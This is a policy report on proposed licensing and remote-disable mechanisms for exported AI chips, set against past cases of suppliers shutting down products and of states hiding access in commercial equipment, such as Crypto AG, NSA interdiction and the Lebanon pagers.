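Two American reports laid out the licensing idea in 2024. In one of them, CNAS proposed "operating licenses" that the maker or a regulator would renew periodically, much as a software company renews a product key. The issuer could withhold renewal if the owner had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement or refused a legally required check. CNAS suggested starting with firmware updates on chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling, and later hardening the chips against tampering. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security.

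CNAS also wrote that none of this requires secret monitoring or insecure "back doors". That is true of a publicly documented licence, but such a licence is still a kill switch in the sense used here.

The second report came from RAND, a US research institute, where Kulp and colleagues divided a licensing system into a licence, a meter and a throttle. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the meter could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. The throttle could limit one function, such as memory transfers, or all of them. Petrie chose clock cycles as the measure because every AI chip can count them and he wanted only to switch chips on or off.

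Petrie's main addition, in April 2024, was to estimate that a firmware version could be ready within a year and that an update could bring it to chips already sold. If governments could not compel owners to install the update, he suggested making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. He also argued that the chip maker should not decide who gets licences, since it might avoid refusing them for fear of bad publicity. The update is the most troubling part for a foreign buyer, who might lose support by declining it.

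Foster took the idea to Congress in May 2025. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) noted that stopping unlicensed chips from booting would be technically harder than checking their location. In a talk later that month, Foster explained that each time a chip boots, it would compare its licence with a trusted timer and not start if the licence had expired. A chip that checked only at boot could presumably keep running past the expiry date until someone restarted it. Petrie's continuous meter would prevent this. The bill Foster co-sponsored provided only for a study of such measures.

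Foster wanted licences to do more than stop smuggling. He expects owners of large clusters to have some duty to report how they use them, and he sees licence renewal as the moment to enforce it. In his example, if Elon Musk decided not to report, the government could raise the matter when his licence next came up. He wanted to split the keys because, he said, other free countries would find it unacceptable for Donald Trump alone to decide who could run their chips. Foster, a leading supporter of time-limited licences, therefore shares the critics' worry about a single issuing state, but he believes shared control can solve it.

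Researchers have since proposed stronger and broader designs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, describe a separate processor on the device that could let others verify claims about what the chip has done and will do, mainly to support international agreements. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, from September 2025, suggests that later versions could license a chip only for particular AI models or approved workloads. The license issuer could then decide what an owner computes as well as whether the chip runs.

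### What Nvidia's chips already contain

Nvidia told Reuters that no feature in its GPUs lets Nvidia or a remote actor disable them, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. Chinese regulators have cited claims that the H20 has such a feature, but none of the public documents discussed here describes a remote stop command or an expiring operating licence in a current Nvidia data-centre chip.

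Petrie and Foster describe many of the parts that a licensing system would use. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which lists secure boot, which checks the firmware's signature at start-up, and rollback protection, which stops an owner from going back to an older version. Together these would prevent an owner from removing a licence check once it was in the firmware. Foster says that Nvidia's modules also contain a trusted timer, which a chip would need to tell whether a six-month licence had expired.

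Petrie could not tell from public documents how much secure memory the H100 has left for recording used licences, and a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. Foster found that Nvidia's manuals were inconsistent about a debug mode that appears to bypass secure boot. This mode would defeat any licence check unless Nvidia disabled it on exported chips.

Chip makers have restricted their products in similar ways for commercial reasons. Intel sells licences that unlock certain functions of its processors, under the name Intel On Demand, and in 2021 Nvidia limited the use of some GPUs for mining cryptocurrency. Petrie thinks a basic licence check would probably be simpler than the mining limit, because the chip would not have to detect what kind of work it was doing.

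## Suppliers that have switched off equipment and services

Suppliers in other industries have disabled whole products that customers had already paid for, or have been credibly accused of doing so, whereas Intel and Nvidia limited only some of a chip's functions. As far as the public record shows, no law required these suppliers to build in a way to do this. They could already update, service or track their products, or they ran the online service that the customer depended on.

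The cases differ in who wanted the shutdown: a supplier protecting its sales, someone acting against theft or crime, or a government. They also differ in whether the owner could have prevented it by disconnecting.

| Case | What stopped | Reported means | Would disconnecting have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newag trains, Poland, 2022 | Trains at an independent workshop | Rules in the train's own software | No |
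| Deye inverters, United States, 2024 | Home solar systems | A message or update over the internet | Probably |
| John Deere machines, Ukraine, 2022 | Looted harvesters and tractors | A remote lock | Perhaps, if done early enough |
| Starlink terminals, Myanmar, 2025 | Satellite internet | Refusal of service | No, the terminal needs the network |
| Microsoft's customers, 2025 | E-mail and office software | Loss of accounts | No |
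| Anthropic's models, 2026 | Access to two AI models | Withdrawal of the service | No |
| ASML's machines, Taiwan | Nothing so far | A remote service link | Unclear |

People who rent an online service know that the supplier can end it. Buyers of trains and inverters had less reason to expect that a supplier could disable their equipment, and they seem to have found out when it stopped working. Because a shutdown function usually becomes public only when someone uses it, these cases cannot show how many other products have one, or how often suppliers that could use one choose not to.

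### Trains and solar inverters

In spring 2022, the independent Polish workshop SPS finished overhauling the first of eleven Impuls trains for Lower Silesian Railways, but the train would not move. London Reconnections reports that SPS had won the contract for the overhaul these trains require after a million kilometres. The trains' manufacturer, Newag, also sells maintenance, so it competed with SPS.

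SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish hackers, who studied the software for two months and got the trains running again. They presented their findings at a security conference in December 2023. They concluded that Newag had deliberately interfered with the software to force failures, according to Railway Supply.

According to RAILTARGET, SPS says the software stored locations and conditions in which the trains were not to run. The hackers also reportedly found versions meant to stop a train if anyone replaced a part without authorisation, or once it had travelled a million kilometres. A lock at that distance would stop a train just as its operator was choosing a workshop for its major overhaul. The software could apply all of these rules without a signal from outside. The location rule works much like the location locks researchers have proposed for chips, except that Newag allegedly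 kept it secret.

Newag rejects the allegations as slander by competitors. According to ROLLINGSTOCK Agency, Newag argues that maintenance brings in only about 5% of its revenue but is SPS's main business, that it had no physical access to the trains after delivery, and that the control software runs without an internet connection. The revenue figure makes the supposed motive less plausible. The other two points are weaker, because a location rule could have been in the software at delivery and would need no connection afterwards.

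Other operators' experience also counts against the denial. Dragon Sector looked into faults in 29 trains belonging to ten operators. One of those operators, SKM Warszawa, told Gizmodo that it had recorded a case matching the hackers' account. Another, Polregio, told the Polish news site Onet that its Newag trains were still failing to start.

Newag demanded that the repaired trains be taken out of service immediately, arguing that the hacking might have made them unsafe, 404 Media reported. But when it claimed damages, it accepted that the hackers had not modified the software in the trains' controllers, according to mjd.id.au (2024). Newag is suing SPS and Dragon Sector in the District Court of Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, seeking €1.37 million. SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the trains' downtime, according to *Litigation over IT scandal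 involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024).

A data centre owner would find it harder to expose a lock like this. SPS had a commercial reason to pay for the investigation, and the trains failed in a place that suggested the cause. Few independent workshops repair AI chips, and the signature check on a GPU's firmware would stop them from removing any lock they found.

The Deye case was about sales territory. Deye is a Chinese manufacturer of inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that household appliances use. The American company Sol-Ark has exclusive US rights to Deye's inverters and sells them under its own name, but other traders had imported them outside this arrangement. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that some of these units stopped working on 15 November 2024.

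Four days later EG4 Electronics (2024), which sells competing inverters, and its partner Luxpowertek issued a joint statement about reports that homeowners' inverters had been disabled without authorisation. They said that messages on the systems had referred to exclusivity agreements. An installer in Ohio, posting as solarken in *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, had heard that a firmware update was responsible. He understood that many owners did not know their inverters were unofficial until their systems stopped.

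Deye's account, reported in heise online's *Photovoltaics*, is much narrower. The company says that "a few inverters" in the United States displayed a pop-up message and that it did not remotely control or affect any device. It adds that its contracts forbid distributors to sell products in the US that lack certification from UL, a safety-testing organisation. The two accounts conflict on whether Deye stopped any inverters, and EG4 had an interest in making a rival look bad. But even in Deye's account, something selected certain inverters in one country and made them display a message.

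A company that buys GPUs in good faith from a reseller who had no right to export them would be in much the same position as these homeowners. The lock would harm the final buyer, while the trader who broke the rules might already have the money. But the company would have better defences than a household. According to the Rossmann Group wiki, a consumer-rights site, the shutdown affected inverters connected to the internet, and a data centre has staff and firewalls to control such connections.

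### Stolen tractors and scammers' satellite dishes

In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer. They hauled some of the machines 1,100 km to Chechnya but could not start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. People in Ukraine tracked the machines by GPS as far as the village of Zakhan Yurt. CNN reported this account, which DW notes relied on an unnamed source in Melitopol.

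Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, reports that the dealer, Agrotek, applied the lock. The Drive notes that the reports do not identify who used it, and that John Deere itself can control various functions of its machines wirelessly. If Agrotek locked its own stock, it was using the function as an owner, like someone remotely wiping their own phone. The same lock would have been a kill switch if a farmer had already bought the harvester.

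CNN's source also said that consultants in Russia were trying to bypass the protection. Even if they succeeded, the delay would have hurt the looters, because a harvester is worth little after the harvest. Supporters of chip controls could reasonably argue that delay also matters for AI chips, which lose value as newer ones appear. But unlike the looted harvesters, a smuggled chip has usually been paid for. The manufacturer or a dealer has the money, and the buyer abroad may have broken no local law, so the objection comes from a government that did not want the chip to go there.

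Customers of the US company SpaceX connect to its Starlink satellites through dishes called terminals. In October 2025 SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar, according to Arab News' *SpaceX says ‘disabled’ 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers* (2025). Fraudsters in these centres target foreigners with romance and business cons. Myanmar's army had just raided one of the centres, KK Park, and seized 30 terminals.

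Starlink had no licence to operate in Myanmar, so the users had little claim to the service. Slashdot's *SpaceX Disables 2,500 Starlink Terminals Allegedly Used By Asian Scam Centers* quotes Ars Technica, which noted that SpaceX can disable single terminals by their identity numbers or block an area with a geofence. SpaceX did not say which method it had used. The choice would matter to people living nearby, because a geofence around a compound also cuts off any household or clinic within the blocked area.

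Lauren Dreyer, who runs Starlink's business operations, presented the shutdown as SpaceX enforcing its own rules, but the US government was also applying pressure. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* records that a congressional committee began investigating Starlink that October. In November the Justice Department issued warrants to seize terminals in scam compounds and indicated that SpaceX should cut off those terminals. Stimson judges that SpaceX responded only minimally.

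So critics mainly faulted SpaceX for using its switch too little. A chip maker with a similar power would probably face the same criticism whenever its products turned up in a forbidden country, even if it had promised customers to use that power only rarely. But unlike a Starlink dish, which is useless without SpaceX's satellites, a GPU can compute without any service from its maker.

### Sanctions and export controls

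On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds a large stake. Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. Employees lost Outlook e-mail and Teams messaging, and Nayara turned to the Indian provider Rediff as a stopgap, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. According to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara also complained that it could not access its own data, although it had fully paid for its licences.

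The refinery cut its operations at about the same time, but for other reasons. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Within days Microsoft restored the services and Nayara withdrew its petition, according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. Nayara credited the court's prompt intervention. In a statement quoted in Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*, Microsoft said it was committed to its customers and was still in talks with the European authorities.

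In this case, an American supplier cut off an Indian customer over European sanctions. Nayara argued that Microsoft had acted solely on its own "unilateral interpretation" of the EU's rules (WorldECR, *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension*, 2025). Microsoft quickly restored the service, which lends this some support, since a clear legal duty to cut it off would presumably have prevented that. Chip buyers may therefore have to worry about more than the supplier's home government, because a supplier with a large business in Europe may also stop serving a customer to avoid the risk of breaking European law.

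Nayara was especially exposed to a cutoff because Microsoft held some of its data. A company that runs its own GPUs and stores its own files would not lose access to them this way, but one that rents GPUs from a neocloud might.

The dispute over the International Criminal Court (ICC), the war-crimes tribunal in The Hague, began with its chief prosecutor's e-mail account. President Trump imposed sanctions on the prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. That May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*).

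Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had not ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Both statements could be true, because an organisation's service continues when one user loses an account.

In February 2026 another executive, Hugh Milward, went further and told British MPs that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to cut Khan off. He said the court had known throughout about Microsoft's discussions with the US government. When an MP objected that Microsoft had had to follow the sanctions, Milward answered "We did", then repeated that the court controls its own users' accounts, according to the transcript in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later apologised to Parliament for an "inaccuracy" in this evidence,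 according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, which summarises a report by The Register. The apology makes the court staff's version more likely, but it does not show exactly what Microsoft did or whether officials had asked for it.

The court decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. But non-American suppliers can also fear American sanctions. *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), from the Russian trade site CNews, reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure e-mail, gave up its contracts with the court in September 2026. Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) reported the same month that Microsoft had also stopped working with the court, but that report relies on one defence lawyer's remarks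 to the Russian state news agency TASS.

On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the International Criminal Court as an institution. American companies and individuals have six months to wind down their business with the court, according to *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026). Technology companies are among those that must do so, according to *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026).

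Sanctions like these do not stop a server that the court already owns, unless its chips depend on licences that must be renewed. If an American company issued the licences, renewing them would probably count as doing business with the court. An order to end all business would then shut the chips down, even if no official had thought about a kill switch.

The US government has also used export-control law, the same law that restricts chip sales, to interrupt a service already in use. The American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of its Mythos 5 model, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models, its two most advanced, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

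The Brennan Center (2026), a US legal policy institute, describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. An online service can rarely be sure of its users' nationality, which may explain why Anthropic withdrew the models altogether. The government acted over potential security concerns. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the government's action an overreaction to predictable risks and the approval process "opaque, almost vibes-based". The government has since drawn up what it calls a voluntary framework for new models, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

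Anthropic's customers had bought access to models on computers that Anthropic controls or rents, so the company needed no special function to carry out the order. A buyer who has taken delivery of a GPU is in a much stronger position, but the episode is still relevant to foreign chip buyers. The Commerce Department, which would also administer the Chip Security Act, used powers it already had to act three days after the release, and customers waited 19 days for the models to return. Officials were worried about what the models could do and were not trying to force a concession from the customers' governments, so the case is better evidence that the department can act quickly than that it would use chips for coercion.

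### Chip-making machines in Taiwan

The case closest to AI chips concerns the machines used to make them. In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the world's most advanced chip-making machines if China invaded Taiwan. Nobody is known to have used this ability. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses them to make chips for Nvidia and others. The sources said ASML had reassured Dutch officials about its ability to disable the machines. The machines need regular servicing and updates, and ASML could reportedly force a shutdown as part of that remote support.

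In this scenario the supplier and the owner would probably both want the shutdown. An invasion would threaten TSMC's control of its factories, and a disabled machine would be less useful to the invader, as the disabled harvesters were in Chechnya. Publicity may even help, because the switch can deter an invasion only if Beijing believes it exists. A mandated kill switch in an exported GPU would instead put the supplier and the owner at odds, since the owner would lose the use of the chip.

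ASML could probably also halt a factory without a kill switch, though more slowly, by withdrawing its staff. Its machines need specialist engineers and spare parts to stay in production, whereas a GPU can run for years without servicing by Nvidia.

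## States that have hidden access in commercial equipment

Most buyers in those cases discovered the supplier's power when their equipment stopped working. But a state that wants to spy through equipment has reason to keep its access secret, because the access is most useful while the buyer suspects nothing. Such operations tend to become public late, through leaks or press reports that outsiders cannot check.

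The table grades the best-known cases by the evidence for them. "Proved" means internal documents or a technical test show the access. "Officially admitted" means the government responsible has acknowledged it. "Disputed" means named parties in a position to know deny the story, and nobody has publicly produced the altered equipment.

| Case | How the access got there | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG cipher machines, 1970 to 2018 | Spy agencies owned the maker | Proved |
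| Network equipment, documents published in 2014 | A US agency altered it in transit | Proved |
| Pagers in Lebanon, 2024 | Israel supplied them with explosives inside | Officially admitted |
| Trackers in AI server shipments, 2025 | US authorities hid them in boxes or servers | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Super Micro circuit boards, 2018 | Chinese agents allegedly added a tiny chip | Disputed |
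| Chinese solar inverters, 2025 | Undocumented communication devices | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Yutong buses, 2025 | The maker's own update channel | Proved, but disclosed |

### A cipher company that two spy agencies owned

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold governments machines for encrypting messages to their diplomats, soldiers and spies. From 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post article, is based mainly on a 96-page internal CIA history completed in 2004 and a German oral history from 2008.

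The United States influenced the company long before it owned shares. In 1951 Crypto's founder, Boris Hagelin, made a deal with William Friedman, an American codebreaker and old friend. Hagelin would sell his most sophisticated machines only to countries that Washington approved, and sell older, weaker ones to the rest. In return he would receive up to $700,000 in advance to cover lost sales, and from 1960 the CIA also paid him a retainer of $70,000 a year. When he was nearly 80, the two agencies bought him out for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies and bearer shares, which don't require a registered name, and only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

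The sabotage of the machines themselves began in the 1960s, when Hagelin needed outside help to move from gears to electronics. In 1967 Crypto released the H-460, whose inner workings the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, had designed. Broadly, an electronic cipher machine generates a long stream of random-looking characters and adds one to each letter of the message. The receiver's machine, with the same settings, generates the same stream and subtracts it. The method is safe only if the stream doesn't repeat. An NSA analyst, Peter Jenks, realised a circuit could appear to produce endless random characters while repeating often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern.

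A small example shows why repetition is fatal. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, and start again at 0 after 25. Suppose that the stream produces a 7, then repeats and produces the same 7 later on. The first time, the sender encrypts C, which is 2, and transmits 9. The second time, the sender encrypts T, which is 19, and transmits 26, which wraps round to 0. An eavesdropper who subtracts 9 from 0 gets −9, or 17 after wrapping, and 17 is exactly the gap between C and T. The secret character has dropped out:

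c₂ − c₁ = (m₂ + k) − (m₁ + k) = m₂ − m₁

Here m₁ and m₂ are the original letters, k is the repeated character and c₁ and c₂ are the transmitted letters. An eavesdropper who correctly guesses a stock phrase in one message, such as an ambassador's title, can read the letters in the matching places of the other message.

According to Miller, the rigged algorithms sometimes cut a codebreaking job from months to seconds. The agencies still had to intercept the messages, from the air or from cables. Miller also writes that the NSA did not install crude "back doors", meaning that the machines did not reveal their keys. A deliberate, secret weakness is still a backdoor as this report uses the term.

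The documents indicate that more than 120 countries used Crypto equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s, and identify at least 62 customers. The company always made a secure version for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else. Few governments counted as friendly, since the Americans also spied on NATO members such as Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy. At times, including in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines. According to the CIA history, 80 to 90% of Iran's traffic was readable. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, President Carter often called the NSA's director to ask how Tehran was reacting to the latest messages, and the director says he could answer about 85% of the time.

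The BND grew afraid of exposure and sold its share to the CIA in 1993 for $17 million. The CIA continued the operation until 2018, when it sold off the company's assets. Miller relies on current and former officials for the 2018 date because the CIA history covers events only to the mid-1990s, though it contains signs that the operation was still running when its writers finished.

Many people came close to the truth. In 1977 Crypto's chief executive fired Peter Frutiger, an engineer who had apparently fixed the weakness in Syria's machines, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. A year later the company hired Mengia Caflisch, who designed an algorithm so strong that NSA officials worried they could not break it. The algorithm went into 50 machines before executives noticed, and they sold those machines to banks to keep them away from governments.

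The agencies then installed a Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, as the company's scientific adviser. They also agreed that new weaknesses had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if found, easy to pass off as human error, so that a backdoor would look like an ordinary vulnerability.

Suspicious customers were easy to reassure. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina believed that its Crypto equipment had exposed its communications to Britain. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Buehler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, until the company paid $1 million. Buehler knew nothing about the CIA's role in the company. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended contracts after he went public, but Iran resumed buying almost at once.

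The Crypto AG operation lasted 48 years, even though some of the company's engineers worked out that something was wrong and a few acted on it. This weakens a common argument that a big company would struggle to hide a backdoor because so many engineers would have to keep quiet.

### How firmly the Crypto case is established

The CIA and the BND declined to comment on Miller's article, but American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. Swissinfo notes that former German minister Bernd Schmidbauer confirmed the operation in full. The US government has not publicly acknowledged it.

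There is enough evidence to call the Crypto AG case proved. The best independent confirmation comes from the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel). For its report *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the committee heard 32 current and former federal officials and staff and obtained the Swiss secret service's operational files. It found no reason to doubt that the CIA history was authentic, although the history gets some details about Switzerland wrong. The Swiss government's formal reply, the Federal Council's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates* (2021), also describes the joint American and German ownership.

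GPDel itself discovered that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG and that the company exported "weak" devices. The service began working to break the devices' encryption itself, and later obtained the technical details with American consent. When the federal police investigated Crypto AG in 1994 and 1995, the intelligence service told them it had no indication that foreign agencies were behind the company. The police traced the ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German money, then gave up.

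States other than Switzerland also benefited. Denmark, Sweden, West Germany, the Netherlands and France belonged to an alliance whose members swapped the weakened algorithms, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation of GPDel's summary with added commentary. A weakness that one state plants can evidently serve others, with or without its permission, as unknown intruders later showed by exploiting Dual EC, a suspect random-number method, in Juniper's firewalls.

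GPDel believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, partly, it thinks, because they could inspect the machines and even influence their design. It argues that a government can do this only with suppliers that develop and build their products at home, and that buying encryption from abroad would be irresponsible. But a domestic supplier was not a sufficient safeguard. Another Swiss manufacturer, which the broadcaster SRF later identified as Omnisec, sold insecure devices to the federal government. Its customers reportedly included the secret services and the bank UBS. The inspections seem to have mattered more than where the supplier was based. Inspection might therefore offer some protection to countries that will never make their own AI chips, though they would have to persuade a foreign chip maker to allow similar access.

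### Equipment altered on its way to the buyer

Interdiction, the interception of equipment in transit in order to alter it before the buyer receives it, does not need the maker's help. The NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal newsletter item, explains how the agency does it:

1. The agency intercepts servers, routers and other network devices on their way to a target.
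2. It redirects them to a secret location, where staff open the packages carefully.
3. The staff install a "beacon implant", which can later contact the agency over the internet.
4. They repack the devices and put them back in transit to the original destination.

In one case, a beacon in an altered device called back after several months. The NSA knew the device was going to Syria's state telecoms company for use in the country's internet backbone, but discovered only after it was installed that the mobile phone network ran over the same backbone. This let the agency collect call records, which show who rang whom and where they were, and through them it reached other mobile networks in the region. It could also collect the content of targets' calls from a telephone exchange.

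*Der Spiegel* first reported on the NSA's interception of packages en route to customers in December 2013. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published photographs of staff opening a box from Cisco, a large American maker of network equipment, according to *Cisco slams NSA for intercepting packages en route to customers* (2014). Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama on 15 May, asking for new "rules of the road" on surveillance and warning of damage to American technology sales. "We simply cannot operate this way," he wrote, as Scuiletti reported in *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance* (2014). Cisco's head of legal affairs said the government had "overreached" in some of its actions, according to SecurityWeek.

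Cisco's *Customer Recommendations*, first issued the day after the letter, said that the company does not work with any government to weaken its products. It also pointed out, fairly, that the published material named no specific Cisco product and revealed no implant technique. The NSA's own newsletter proves the practice, and the photographs tie it to Cisco, but the newsletter does not identify the maker of the Syrian equipment.

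Cisco mostly advised customers to tighten their networks and watch the traffic leaving their devices. Watching traffic makes sense against a beacon, which has to contact someone to be useful, though catching one that stays silent for months would take long monitoring. By March 2015 Cisco was also offering to ship equipment to fake addresses, as the security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015). One of his readers objected that the NSA might have access to Cisco's customer database. Another suggested sealing each unit and letting the buyer compare the seal with a factory photograph, which would at least help to reveal tampering.

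Because of interdiction, even an honest assurance from an AI chip maker may not cover the machine that arrives. The signature check on firmware offers some protection, but only for the GPU. An agency could instead add something elsewhere on the server board or alter the management controller. But interdiction takes staff, time and physical access for every shipment, so it suits selected targets. A state could not easily use it to control every chip that a company exports.

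### The exploding pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah exploded at about the same time. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. That November, a spokesman for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu confirmed that Netanyahu had approved the pager operation.

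The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. Former Israeli agents later told the American programme *60 Minutes* that Israel had used front companies to get the devices to Hezbollah. As at Crypto AG, the state had become the supplier, but here it served only one customer and used another company's brand.

The pager case is relevant to AI chips because the pagers worked normally until the attack. Hezbollah had bought pagers partly because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones, and this precaution led it to the altered product. A buyer who avoids American chips and chooses a "safe" alternative from an unfamiliar reseller could make a similar mistake. AI chips do not contain explosives, however, and nothing in this case suggests that firmware could make one explode.

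### Trackers in shipments of AI servers

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought might illegally end up in China. Two people with direct knowledge of the tactic told Reuters that it applied only to selected shipments under investigation, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Five other people in the server supply chain said they knew about trackers in servers from makers such as Dell and Super Micro, with chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to BusinessDay's version of the story. Many outlets carried the story, but they all relied on Reuters, so they don't independently confirm it.

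Some trackers were as big as a smartphone and others much smaller, and investigators sometimes used both together, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). They were usually in the packaging but sometimes inside the servers, according to Crouse's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (2025). The supply-chain sources did not know who had installed them. They thought the Commerce Department's export-control bureau was probably responsible, perhaps with Homeland Security investigators or the FBI, according to The American Bazaar. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities had used the trackers on chips, or when they began. The method is decades old, and American investigators have used it to follow other export-controlled goods such as aircraft parts.

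The report is plausible, since it describes a familiar police technique and two groups of sources support it. But it rests on people whom Reuters did not name, and it should not be cited as proof that Nvidia's chips can report where they are. A tracker of this kind is a separate object that travels with the chip, and it differs from a location feature in several practical ways:

- **Coverage.** Investigators choose particular shipments. A feature in the chip or its firmware would be in every unit of that model.
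- **Timing.** A tracker with its own battery and radio can report from a lorry or a warehouse, where an unpowered chip cannot answer a location check.
- **Removal.** The buyer can throw away the packaging, or open the server and take the tracker out. An owner cannot remove a function from signed firmware.
- **Reach.** A tracker in a box has no connection to the processor, so it cannot read the chip's work or stop it.

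The last two differences shrink when the device is hidden inside the server. A technician who finds an unexplained circuit cannot tell at a glance whether it only reports a position or also connects to the board, and the NSA hid its beacons in equipment in much the same way. Honest buyers would also have had no notice of the tracker, whereas the Chip Security Act would at least set out a location requirement in public law.

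Opponents of mandated controls can use the report to argue that the authorities already have a way to catch smugglers without changing every chip. Supporters can answer that trackers help only with shipments that investigators already suspect, and that smugglers who have read about the trackers will search the boxes for them.

### Claims that nobody has proved

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* published *The Big Hack*, which said that Chinese agents had added a chip about the size of a grain of rice to circuit boards made for Super Micro. According to the magazine's unnamed sources, the altered servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Super Micro denied the report in unusually direct terms. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies, and Super Micro later announced that an outside investigation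 had found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a follow-up in 2021.

The tampering Bloomberg described is possible. A small component in the right place on a server board could interfere with the management controller, and the NSA had shown that a state would attempt this kind of operation. But nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. Any security researcher who found one would become famous, so eight years without an example count heavily against the story as Bloomberg told it. A narrower operation is still possible, against a few machines that their owners or a government then kept secret.

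The claim about Chinese solar inverters is more recent and more modest. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take apart imported equipment had found communication devices that the product documents did not list, including cellular radios in some batteries. The report cited two unnamed people and did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. A hidden radio could bypass the firewall that a utility relies on to keep outsiders away from its inverters. But remote servicing is a normal feature of inverters, and manufacturers sometimes carelessly leave parts out of their documents. Without a named product to examine, other engineers cannot tell whether the devices were meant for hidden access or ordinary servicing. The Deye inverters that reportedly stopped working in 2024 do not settle the question, because they were openly connected to the internet.

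In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, Norway, took two electric buses underground, away from outside signals, and examined their systems. One was from the Chinese maker Yutong and the other from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network for software updates and diagnostics, and that this access included the controls for the battery and power supply. It concluded that Yutong could, in theory, use this access to stop the bus. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

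Ruter did not find that Yutong had misused the connection. The update channel was a documented service, so it was not a backdoor in the sense used here. Yutong says it uses the data for maintenance and follows local law. The operator could cut the connection by removing the SIM card, but would then lose remote updates. Still, the channel gave a foreign company a possible way to disable a public bus, so Ruter planned stricter security requirements for future purchases. Its finding is more useful to a buyer than the two more dramatic stories because it identifies a product, a channel and a way to close it.

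### From past cases to a particular chip

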